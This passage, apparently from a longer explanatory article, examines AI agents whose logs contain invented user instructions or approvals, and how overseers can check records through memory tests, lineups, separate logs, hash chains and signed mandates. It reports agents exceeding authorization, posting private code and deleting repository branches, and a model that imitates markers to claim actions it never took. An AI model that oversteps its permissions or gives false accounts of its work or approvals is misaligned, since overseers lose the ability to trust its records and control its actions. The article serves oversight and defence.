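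Safeguards inside a summary can fail too. TechNewsWorld describes a system whose developers added markers to the compressed memory to show which actions the model had really performed. The model learned to imitate the markers and used them in claims about actions it had never performed. A model could presumably imitate a marker for "the user approved this" in the same way.

Agents often do more than their users authorized. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tested four models on 286 simulated tasks. In one, a user asked the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posted private code there from the user's account. Overall, the agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 14.0% when they had consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they hadn't. The agents decided when to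 ask, so part of this gap may come from differences between the tasks.

The experiment measured what agents did, not what they wrote down afterwards. An agent that over-reads an instruction creates a false record only if it then says the user requested the action. Anthropic mentions a real case from its internal incident log, in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. The company says it documented this pattern in the system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model.

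Developers' instructions may encourage agents to read too much into what users say. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco quotes a passage from Claude Code's standing instructions, as the agent reported them, according to which the user "cannot answer questions mid-task" and asking for permission will block the work. If the quotation is accurate, the agent had a reason to guess what its user wanted when it was unsure.

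So far, no one has documented an agent deliberately inventing a user's instruction. A commenter on Young's post worried that an agent could learn to imagine a user's permission to skip a test, because it could then break the rules and still appear obedient. Many of the invented messages approve what the agent had just proposed, but a model that was only predicting text would produce the same messages, because "yes" is the most likely reply to "shall I commit this?" The invented order to stop searching for flights gave the agent no new permission.

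*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. METR found no case in which an agent effectively erased evidence from its logs, but it can't rule out worse cases that companies missed or didn't report. It scores incidents for overreach and deception, but not for whether the agent claimed to have permission, so its figures don't show how often agents do this.

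Anthropic's July release also added a rule to stop agents from tampering with their conversation files when they work without asking for approval of each action. The company evidently considers tampering possible, but its release notes don't describe an agent adding a false instruction to those files.

### Users who were there to object

In most of these cases, the user was at the keyboard or came back soon enough to know what they had typed. The user in the March case could say "I didn't type that" because they were watching when the message appeared. None of the reports involves a person who read an invented instruction weeks later and had to decide whether they had written it.

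The reports are also a biased sample, since people post about messages they recognize as false. Dwyer suspects that people notice only when an agent "gives itself permission to do something bad". Someone who scrolls past an invented "yes, please commit" and assumes they typed it won't report it. People would be more likely to make this mistake after a delay, as they were with altered witness statements. An invented approval may be especially hard to catch because it often says what the user would have said anyway.

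A delay between an agent inventing an instruction and the overseer reading it is most likely in long unattended jobs like the one Young describes. An agent could invent an order on a Friday night, and the overseer might not read it until the following week, among hundreds of genuine entries. Unless the software keeps a reliable record of what the overseer typed, such as a signed one, the overseer would have little besides memory to check the order against. The test suggested for style imitations could also include invented messages from real agent logs.

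## How much a confirmation tells you

When the agent shows the overseer a three-week-old order to delete the old backups and the overseer says "yes, I sent that", the answer is usually evidence that the order is genuine. How strong that evidence is depends on how often people say yes to false records.

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation:

odds that the record is genuine after a yes = odds beforehand × P(yes | genuine) / P(yes | false)

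The odds are the number of genuine records for each false one. P(yes | genuine) is the hit rate, and P(yes | false) is the false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A confirmation multiplies the odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged and a ratio of 10 makes them ten times higher.

### A worked example

Suppose that 5% of the records an agent asks about are false, so there are 19 genuine records for each false one, and that people accept 90% of their genuine instructions.

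The false-alarm rate can be taken from Sagana and colleagues' experiments on typed witness statements. After 48 hours, participants challenged 75% of altered details on the spot and let 25% through. After a month, according to the paper's summary, they challenged 36% and let 64% through.

After 48 hours, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.25, or 3.6. A yes raises the odds that the record is accurate from 19:1 to about 68:1, which lowers the chance of a false record from 5% to 1.4%. After a month, the ratio is only 0.90 / 0.64, or 1.4. A yes then raises the odds to about 27:1, and the chance of a false record is still 3.6%.

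The table shows the same calculation for 2,000 records, 100 of them false.

| | After 48 hours | After a month |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine records the overseer accepts | 1,710 | 1,710 |
| False records the overseer accepts | 25 | 64 |
| Genuine records the overseer denies | 190 | 190 |
| False records the overseer denies | 75 | 36 |
| Chance that a record is false after a yes | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Share of denials that concern genuine instructions | 72% | 84% |

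Most denials are therefore mistakes, because genuine records are much more common than false ones. A denial still raises the chance of a false record from 5% to 28% after 48 hours and to 16% after a month. That is enough to justify investigating, but not to conclude that someone forged the order.

The witness experiments were small. Across the 95% confidence intervals for their detection rates, the chance that a confirmed record is false would range from 1.0% to 1.9% at 48 hours and from 2.9% to 4.1% at a month.

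### Changing the assumptions

Nobody has published how often agent logs contain false instructions, so the 5% could be far off. The rate also depends on why the agent is asking, since a routine check might cover almost all genuine records, while a check after a break-in might cover many false ones.

| False records before asking | False after a yes, 48 hours | False after a yes, one month | Denials that concern genuine instructions, 48 hours | Denials that concern genuine instructions, one month |
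|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 93% | 96% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 72% | 84% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 15% | 35% | 53% |
| 50% | 22% | 42% | 12% | 22% |

In the top row, a record was very probably genuine even before the overseer confirmed it. The overseer's answer matters most in the bottom row, where a record confirmed after a month still has a 42% chance of being false.

The assumption that people accept 90% of their genuine instructions has little effect on how much a yes tells you. Sagana and colleagues' participants wrongly challenged only about 4% of genuine details, which suggests an acceptance rate of 96%. At that rate, the chance that a record is false after a yes is 1.4% at 48 hours and 3.4% at a month, nearly the same as at 90%. If people accepted only 70% of their genuine instructions, the chances would be 1.8% and 4.6%.

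The assumed hit rate affects denials much more than confirmations. After 48 hours, 50% of denials concern genuine instructions if the hit rate is 96%, but 88% do if it is 70%. To decide how to respond when an overseer denies giving an instruction, a company therefore needs to measure how often its overseers deny genuine ones.

The chatbot experiment by Zindulka and colleagues is a partial check because it measured both rates in the same people. After about six days, participants recognized 86.9% of their sentences, close to the assumed 90%, and wrongly accepted 39% of the unseen ones on familiar problems. At these rates, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 and would lower the chance of a false record from 5% to 2.3%, which is between the two results from the witness experiments. The unseen sentences were more like invented instructions than altered ones, but participants were saying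 whether they remembered working on a sentence, not whether they had given an order.

### Typed instructions and clicked approvals

The estimates from witness statements suit instructions that the overseer wrote. A clicked approval is closer to a choice between ready-made options.

In Wu's experiment with swapped chatbot answers, people objected to only 9% of the swaps, moments after choosing. If people likewise accept 91% of false records, and accept 90% of genuine ones, their confirmation carries almost no information. Even if they accepted every genuine record, and 5% of all records were false, a confirmation would lower the chance that a record is false only from 5% to 4.6%.

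Approving an action probably leaves a stronger memory than comparing two unfamiliar answers. The lineup experiments, in which witnesses picked a face, may be a fairer comparison. After 48 hours, participants missed 68% of swapped faces. At that rate, a record that someone confirms would have a 3.8% chance of being false, compared with 1.4% for typed statements of the same age. The same laboratory ran both sets of experiments, but an altered sentence may be easier or harder to notice than a swapped face, regardless of who produced the original.

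These figures also assume that the overseer read what they approved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. In a much smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

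Many approval prompts also give people little to remember. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most of those in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) cites "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Someone who approved that command without opening the file can't later recognize what it did.

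A genuine click may also be weak evidence of what the person wanted. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken the user's original restrictions. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 91.7% of the legitimate requests and 55.0% of the others. When the screen showed the exact action, the original instructions and a full log, they approved 87.5% and 32.5%. Participants were therefore 1.7 times as likely to approve a legitimate request as a forbidden one with the conventional prompt, and 2.7 times as likely with the fuller screen. An overseer can later confirm that a person clicked, but that doesn't establish that the person understood what they were approving.

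An overseer who types only "yes" or "B" in reply to an agent has composed almost nothing, so these replies belong with clicks. Many of the messages that coding agents invented in 2026 were short replies like these.

### Drafts sent in one's own name

Many instructions are drafted by an AI and sent by a person, which falls between typing a message and clicking a button. How well the person recognizes the message later should depend partly on how carefully they read it before sending it. Most research on this comes from email and medicine.

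In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), people answered emails on a phone using AI suggestions. They built 30% of the replies entirely from suggestions and didn't edit them afterwards. But they had selected the suggestions one at a time, so this doesn't mean they sent the replies unread. Recipients are more suspicious. In the workplace survey *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described having to check or edit AI-assisted messages because the sender hadn't, although a recipient can only guess how much the sender reviewed.

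*Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital. The 56 who regularly used AI for medical documents said they checked an average of 70% of its drafts line by line, and 64% of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted AI more checked less (a correlation of −0.31). People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real rate of checking may be lower.

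However, health professionals don't send everything an AI writes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from audit logs that 75 professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. Human checking also removes many errors. *For the record*, a review of medical dictation tools, cites research in which checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

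Reviewers seem to catch wrong statements more easily than missing ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used software to count errors in replies that an AI had drafted for patients. The drafts that clinicians used contained an average of 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in those they discarded. Obvious mistakes, such as including another patient's data, were less common in the drafts they used, while a few subtle omissions, such as failing to refer an urgent case, were slightly more common. But clinicians used only 132 drafts, so the largest of these increases, 1.1 percentage points, amounts to one or two messages. *For the record* gives stronger evidence for the same point, citing simulation studies in which omissions could be especially hard to identify.

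An agent's draft could have the same weakness. An overseer might want to see the list of backups before any deletion, but send the draft without noticing that it leaves out this condition. Three weeks later, they could truthfully confirm that they sent the message, even though it never said what they wanted. None of these studies tested what senders remembered, but Zindulka and colleagues' participants recognized fewer of the AI's sentences than of their own.

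### From witness statements to agent logs

No published experiment seems to have shown people a mix of real and false records of what they told an agent, or what they approved, and asked which were theirs. The closest evidence is the chatbot experiment, which didn't involve instructions. Using witness statements to estimate how well overseers would do therefore takes judgment, and some differences between the two situations suggest overseers would do better while others suggest they would do worse.

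An overseer's log may hold many similar orders, in which case a false entry resembles many true ones. Some users of coding agents, for example, face hundreds of approval prompts in a single session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

False records can also come from real conversations, which makes them plausible. In one case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors rather than by celebrities. The user ignored this and asked when their passport expired, but the assistant's memory software stored the suggestion as the user's preference. If the assistant later asked about it, the user might well remember the subject coming up.

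The wording of the question probably matters less than one might expect. An agent that asks "you told me to delete the old backups, didn't you?" presumes the answer, but Sagana and colleagues' interviewer did too, so the laboratory figures already include some of this effect. However, the researchers counted even a minor expression of doubt, such as "Well, she was a bit overweight," as a detection. If an overseer hesitates in this way and then clicks "yes," a log would record only the yes. Overseers who distrust their own memory may be especially likely to hesitate and then confirm.

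The agent also controls what the overseer sees. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 entries in ChatGPT's stored memories of its users and found that 96% were stored without an explicit request from the user. An agent that selects the records could, by accident or design, show people only those they are likely to accept. After a month, Sagana and colleagues' participants noticed 10% of the changes to how the bystanders left with their bicycles. If a forger's changes were always that subtle, people would accept 90% of them, the same as the assumed rate for genuine records, so a yes would give no evidence that a record was genuine.

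An overseer has some advantages over the witnesses. A direct question such as "did you send this?" raises the possibility that they didn't, while the witnesses had no reason to suspect tampering. An order to delete data also matters more to an overseer than a stranger's hair colour matters to a student. However, the developer survey gives little reason to expect that high stakes will make people check carefully. Respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Wu and colleagues point out that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions carelessly. The difference remained after they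 adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but a survey can't rule out other explanations.

Overseers also know their own plans, so they can reject an order that makes no sense to them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The 34 who had to approve or reject each action allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required and 40.3% of those that went beyond it. The second rate varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

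Yan measured what people would allow at the time, not what they remembered. But if overseers judged past orders the same way, a yes would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 for an order as natural as the phone call and 4.6 for one as odd as the public post. Permanently deleting an old work timesheet, the action most like the backup order, got 12 approvals out of 34, which gives a ratio of 2.7.

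Knowing one's own plans therefore protects best against strange orders, and poorly against a forger who knows those plans or an agent that invents the reply its user would probably have given. The one-month estimate of 3.6% is more likely to be too low than too high for a routine order that the overseer might well have sent, but it is probably too high for an order that would have surprised them even at the time.

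### Asking the same person again

One yes is weak evidence, and repeated yeses from the same person about the same record are not independent evidence, because they depend on the same memory and the same assumptions about what the person would have done. If five yeses were independent, the one-month likelihood ratio of 1.4 would lower the chance of a false record from 5% to 0.9%.

The ratio for a second yes should count only people who have already said yes once. If 99% of them would say yes again to a genuine record and 97% to a false one, the ratio is 1.02, and the second answer adds almost nothing. These percentages are invented, but people may well repeat a yes because they remember it or want to be consistent with it. Reading a false record also makes it more familiar, and in the experiments on altered records, reading one sometimes changed what people remembered.

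Answers about different records can also depend on each other, because some people accept nearly everything. Suppose an intruder forges five orders and overseers accept 64% of forgeries on average. If answers were independent, all five would get through 11% of the time. If 64% of overseers accepted every forgery and the rest accepted none, all five would get through 64% of the time. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. In Wu's experiment, 39 of the 50 participants objected to none of their four swaps, compared with about 34 expected if answers were independent. This suggests that people differ consistently, though a gap that small could be chance.

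The developer survey suggests stronger personal habits. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between kinds of work explained 2.1%. Researchers who study approvals allow for such habits in their statistics. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* collected 960 decisions from its 80 participants, but its analysis didn't treat them as independent.

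For the same reason, a long history of approvals is weak evidence of what an overseer wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. An agent that finds 50 approved deletions in its log shouldn't infer that its overseer wanted all 50, or would want the next one, because the overseer may have thought about the first few and clicked through the rest.

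## Checking an instruction without relying on recognition

A company that can't rely on its overseers to recognize past instructions can either question the overseers in a way that exposes their mistakes or keep records that don't depend on anyone's memory. Most of the evidence on questioning comes from police lineups, while payment companies have developed some of the most detailed plans for keeping records.

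### Asking before showing

In the backup example, the agent could ask "what did you tell me to do about storage last month?" before showing the log entry. If the overseer answers "I told you to archive the old backups," the agent can compare that with the entry and find the change to "delete" without relying on the overseer to notice it. A correct description from an overseer who hasn't seen the entry is better evidence that the order is genuine than a yes from one who has. But people forget routine messages, so "I don't remember" is weak evidence either way.

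The order of the questions matters because seeing a false record can change what someone wants. Cochran and colleagues describe a follow-up to the swapped-photograph experiment in which people chose between the same pairs of faces again. They repeated their original choice over 93% of the time if the experimenter had shown them the face they chose, but only 57% of the time if they had been shown the face they rejected.

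An agent should also record the overseer's first answer, and how sure they were, before responding. *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, from the Association for Psychological Science, summarizes a review by Wixted and Wells, who concluded that a witness's confidence is informative only at the first identification. Later confidence may come from other people's reactions.

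In an experiment described in APS's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, witnesses picked someone from a lineup that didn't include the culprit. About 11% of those who got no feedback later said they had been positive or nearly positive about their choice, compared with 45% of those who had been told "Good, you identified the suspect". An agent that replies "thanks, that matches my records" could have the same effect on an overseer.

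### A lineup of messages

In a police lineup, a witness sees the suspect among "fillers", people the police know to be innocent, so picking a filler is certainly a mistake. When a witness is shown only a single photograph, the police can't tell a mistaken yes from a correct one. According to APS, witnesses in 6,734 real lineups picked the suspect 41% of the time, a filler 24% of the time and nobody 35% of the time, so 37% of their picks were definitely wrong.

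Researchers can also use the fillers to estimate how often witnesses picked the suspect by chance. If each lineup had five fillers and witnesses who guessed were equally likely to pick anyone, guesses would account for about 5 of the 41 percentage points.

A program could test an overseer in the same way by showing "list the old backups", "archive the old backups", "move the old backups" and "delete the old backups", and asking which, if any, they sent. If an intruder had changed "archive" to "delete", the original order would be among the choices.

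The method works less well if the overseer never sent such an order, because people find it hard to notice that the right answer is missing. Wells and colleagues staged a crime for 200 witnesses and warned them that the culprit might not be in the lineup. When the culprit was in the lineup, 54% picked him, 25% picked someone innocent and 21% picked nobody. When the researchers removed him without a replacement, 68% picked someone innocent and 32% picked nobody. Most witnesses who would have picked the culprit apparently chose the next most similar person.

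Fillers still help here because some of the mistaken picks fall on them. If 68% of overseers wrongly picked one of four equally plausible messages, about 17% would pick the forged one. If 54% picked the genuine message when there was one, a pick would have a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, compared with 1.4 for a plain yes after a month. These numbers come from faces, so they illustrate the method but don't predict how well overseers would do.

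The calculation also assumes that the forged message doesn't stand out. *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data* explains that a lineup is fair only if nothing except memory of the culprit distinguishes the suspect from the fillers. This may be hard to achieve with messages, especially if an agent has invented the reply its user was most likely to give. If the fillers were less natural than the invented reply, they would make that reply look more genuine.

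### A questioner who doesn't know the answer

An officer who knows which person is the suspect can steer a witness without meaning to. Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures* summarizes a review by Kovera and Evelo (2017), with an example in which an officer tells witnesses to take their time when they focus on the suspect, but to look at all the photographs when they focus on a filler. Such officers mainly cause witnesses who would have picked a filler to pick the suspect instead, which hides the mistakes that fillers are supposed to reveal. An agent that has read the log could do the same by asking "are you sure?" only when the overseer's answer doesn't match the log.

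Researchers therefore recommend a double-blind procedure, in which neither the witness nor the questioner knows who the suspect is. *Instruction Bias and Lineup Presentation Moderate the Effects of Administrator Knowledge* reports an experiment with 234 pairs of witnesses and questioners. The likelihood of picking a guilty suspect, divided by the likelihood of picking an innocent one, was twice as high when the questioner didn't know who the suspect was.

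Lindsay and Mah (2021) point out in *Eyewitness Identification can be Studied in Social Contexts Online with Large Samples* that such ratios can mislead on their own. A ratio can rise because people have become more reluctant to say yes, even if they are no better at telling true from false. In Wixted's example of two people who discriminate equally well, the more cautious one has a ratio of 5.3 and the other about 2.0. How much double-blind questioning helps also varies considerably between studies.

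A company can easily take the questioning away from the agent, whereas a small police force may struggle to find an officer who doesn't know the suspect. A simple program without a language model could choose the messages, shuffle them and ask a fixed question. It should display the messages instead of reading them aloud, and ask within days if possible, because people noticed far more changes to their own statements under those conditions.

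Lindsay and Mah see merit in computer-run lineups too, but they caution that laboratory studies differ greatly from police work. They write that no real witness has watched a video of the crime and taken a computer test minutes later for course credit. Overseers who review business messages differ even more from the people in these studies than real witnesses do.

### Planting false records

A company could measure how often its overseers accept false records by mixing fabricated ones into a routine review. If the review also includes recent messages that the company knows are genuine, it can use the results in the odds calculation instead of the figures borrowed from witness statements.

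Anthropic has run a similar test on approvals. According to the developer site Hyrax, human testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers stopped roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because they were judging current commands and didn't have to remember anything, the results are more relevant to approval than to memory.

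A few planted records can't measure one person's error rate precisely. If an overseer accepts three out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Even if they reject all 30 records in a larger set, the true rate could still be almost 10%. Comparing two ways of asking takes even more data. Lindsay and Mah calculate that a study needs 214 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 20%.

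Planting false records also has risks. The agent must never see a planted order, because it might carry it out. The company should tell overseers in advance that it plants records, and tell them afterwards which ones were false, because a false record can alter someone's memory. Overseers who expect planted records will probably be more suspicious than usual, so the test may underestimate their error rate in ordinary work.

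### Logs the agent can't edit

The most direct way to find out what an overseer typed is to have the program they type into copy every message to a separate store before the language model reads it. If the agent can read this store but not write to it, an invented message such as "yes, delete the old backups" will have no matching entry.

If the program and the store are secure, the store shows what came through the overseer's keyboard and when, but not who was typing. The store must also receive each message before the agent's software does, or it may permanently preserve a message that the software has wrongly labelled as the user's.

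Each entry should also have a label for the channel it came through, such as typing, a click, a voice message, a scheduled task or another agent. Developers already use role markers for part of this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, states that the application, not the model, always sets a message's role. System, developer and user messages have authority, in descending order. The model's own messages, tool outputs and quoted text in a user's message have none by default.

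Under these rules, a model's own "yes, please commit" could never count as permission. But the rules describe how the model should behave, and models don't always follow role labels. The labels are also only as reliable as the application that adds them, since OpenAI lets developers send any sequence of messages, including "assistant" messages the model didn't write.

A separate store also helps when a conversation becomes too long for the model to process. ChatGPT then drops part of it, and the user may not know which part remains. An agent could look up the exact words of an old instruction in the store instead of relying on a summary or the overseer's memory.

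### Approvals passed on by another agent

Many AI agents delegate work to other agents, so an agent about to delete backups may have received nothing directly from the overseer, only a message from another agent that reads "the user approved this".

OpenAI's rules require such agents to keep to the scope of the original task and to obey later changes, including orders to stop. Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. If the message arrives as a tool's output, the receiving agent should therefore treat it as a report of an approval, which it still has to check.

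The agent could check the report against the separate store or ask the overseer directly. The rules also recommend recording the scope in structured fields, such as permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. Such a record would show whether the overseer permitted deletions at all, but not whether they meant these particular backups, unless someone had written that down.

### How a hash chain and a signature work

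An intruder can still gain control of a separate store, but a hash chain helps reveal later changes to the log. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. In a chain, each hash also depends on the one before it.

You can work out this toy version by hand. Each letter gets the number of its place in the alphabet (a = 1, b = 2 and so on), and you add up the numbers for the message, then add the previous fingerprint.

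| Entry | Letter total | Previous fingerprint | New fingerprint | If "archive" becomes "delete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. list the old backups | 197 | 0 | 197 | 197 |
| 2. archive the old backups | 203 | 197 | 400 | 385 |
| 3. email me when done | 146 | 400 | 546 | 531 |

If an intruder changes "archive" to "delete" in the second entry, the calculated fingerprint becomes 385, which doesn't match the 400 in the log. The intruder could replace the 400 with 385, but then the third fingerprint would be wrong. They could make the whole log consistent again by recalculating every later fingerprint, so the chain protects the log only if someone keeps a recent fingerprint where the intruder can't reach it. A saved copy of 546 would reveal both the changed word and the removal of the last message.

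Anyone could defeat this toy example by finding another message with the same total. Real hash functions produce much longer fingerprints, and cryptographers design them so that finding a second text with the same fingerprint is impractical.

A hash chain doesn't show who wrote an entry, which is why a company might add digital signatures. The overseer's device holds a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA signature scheme, the private key is 7 and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The device signs the second entry as follows:

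1. It divides the fingerprint, 400, by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4.
2. It raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384.
3. It divides that by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, which is the signature.

Anyone can check the signature with the public key. They raise 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, and divide by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the fingerprint. For the altered entry, the fingerprint 385 leaves a remainder of 22, so the same signature fails. Anyone could work out this toy private key from the number 33, so real keys use much larger numbers.

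A valid signature shows that someone used the private key on exactly this text. An intruder could still delete a signed order or reuse an old one. To prevent this, the signed text should include a date, an expiry time and a unique number as well as the previous fingerprint.

### Signed mandates for purchases

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signatures to purchases made by AI agents. Google later donated it to the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that announced on 28 April that it would develop standards for agents that act and pay on a user's behalf. Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a related scheme it had developed with Google.

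AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed authorizations called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what an agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how the agent may pay. Either can be "closed", authorizing one specific purchase, or "open", setting limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose.

If the user is present, the merchant sends the agent a signed description of the purchase. The agent passes the proposed mandates to a "Trusted Surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code without a language model. This screen shows the user the purchase and obtains their signature. The closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's description, so nobody can attach the approval to a different purchase.

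If the user won't be present, they approve open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent then finds a purchase and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies must use ordinary code to check that the purchase is within the user's limits, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

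In a dispute, investigators recalculate the hashes and check that the mandates match the receipts. They can then use the mandates as evidence of what the user and each company saw, without anyone having to remember the purchase. A file management system could work similarly. The overseer might sign an open mandate, valid until Friday, to archive backups older than 90 days, and any deletion would need a closed mandate with a hash of the exact list of files.

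But the agent writes the mandates from its interpretation of what the user wants, and AP2 doesn't specify how it should arrive at that interpretation. A user could sign a draft without noticing that it leaves out a condition, as people do with AI-written messages. AP2 also allows companies to accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers instead of requiring the user's own key. In that case, the evidence is only as good as the provider's checks. The specification also doesn't cover how one agent passes a mandate to another or how long companies must keep the records.

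### Permission to enter, permission to act

Accurate records may not show whether someone authorized an action. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer records an order from the user's account, the payment service records the charge, and the agent provider records the instruction not to buy. All three records are correct, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

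The purchase goes through because the user gave the agent general access to the account, perhaps weeks earlier. The retailer receives a valid access token, the data that lets a program use someone's account, and has no way of knowing about the restriction on this task. The agent with the backups could also delete them against the overseer's instructions if it has standing permission to manage files, since the storage system would accept the deletion.

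Luitel argues that a reliable system needs five things:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent and the task
- limits for that particular task
- a reference number that connects the companies' records
- a check before each action
- records that reveal later changes

AP2 provides some of these for payments, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence linking different companies' records.

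Even complete records wouldn't show what was in the user's mind. A signature shows that someone used a key, but that person may not have understood the instruction or may have changed their mind since. A voice match is weaker evidence, because it shows only that a recording sounds like someone.

### Asking less often

Asking for approval more often can make each approval less informative. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so this rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. But the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of dangerous commands. If people approve about 97% of safe commands, they are only about 1.1 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one, although the two figures come from different groups. Anthropic published the 97% figure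 to support its decision to ask users less often.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may have many reasons, such as preferring a different approach, but they don't approve plans automatically. OpenAI likewise warns that constant requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything.

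The decision to ask should therefore depend on how much a mistake would cost. In the earlier example, a confirmed record still has a 3.6% chance of being false after a month. If another question takes a minute of the overseer's time, worth $1, and always catches a false order, it is worth asking if a wrong deletion would cost more than about $28. If it catches only half of false orders, the threshold is about $56. The real threshold is higher because each extra question also takes attention from later ones.

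An agent can often avoid having to decide whether an instruction is genuine by choosing a reversible action. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. Moving the backups to cheaper storage for a month would also limit the damage from a forged order. But if the backups contain personal data that the company has to erase, keeping them could be the worse mistake.

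### Do you want this now?

When the agent does have to ask before an irreversible action, it usually needs to know what the overseer wants today, so "Do you want me to delete these backups now?" is a better question than "Did you tell me to delete them?" The overseer can answer it without remembering whether they gave the order, and can consider what has happened in the past three weeks. They may have given the order but since learned that the auditors need the backups, or they may never have given it but want the deletion anyway.

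The agent should ask for the new decision before mentioning the old order. Asking "You asked for this on the 14th, shall I go ahead?" encourages the overseer to be consistent with something they may never have said. It would be better for the agent to list the exact files, explain that deletion is permanent, and offer to delete, archive or keep them. The agent can then show the old entry if it conflicts with the answer.

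A new decision can still be careless, like many of the approvals in the experiments on permission prompts. But the question removes one source of error, because a forged record no longer gives the order any authority.

Expiry dates can make this the normal procedure. OpenAI's rules require each agreed scope to have a time limit, after which the model must stop until someone confirms a new scope. If the order to delete the backups had expired after two days, the agent would have had to ask again in any case. The overseer could sign the new decision on a trusted screen, giving the agent a record of exactly what they approved.

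Some questions are unavoidably about the past. A bank investigating a disputed payment needs to know what the customer authorized at the time, and the company needs to know whether someone tampered with its log. If the overseer says "yes, delete them now", the agent can go ahead, but someone should still investigate any log entry that has no match in the separate store.
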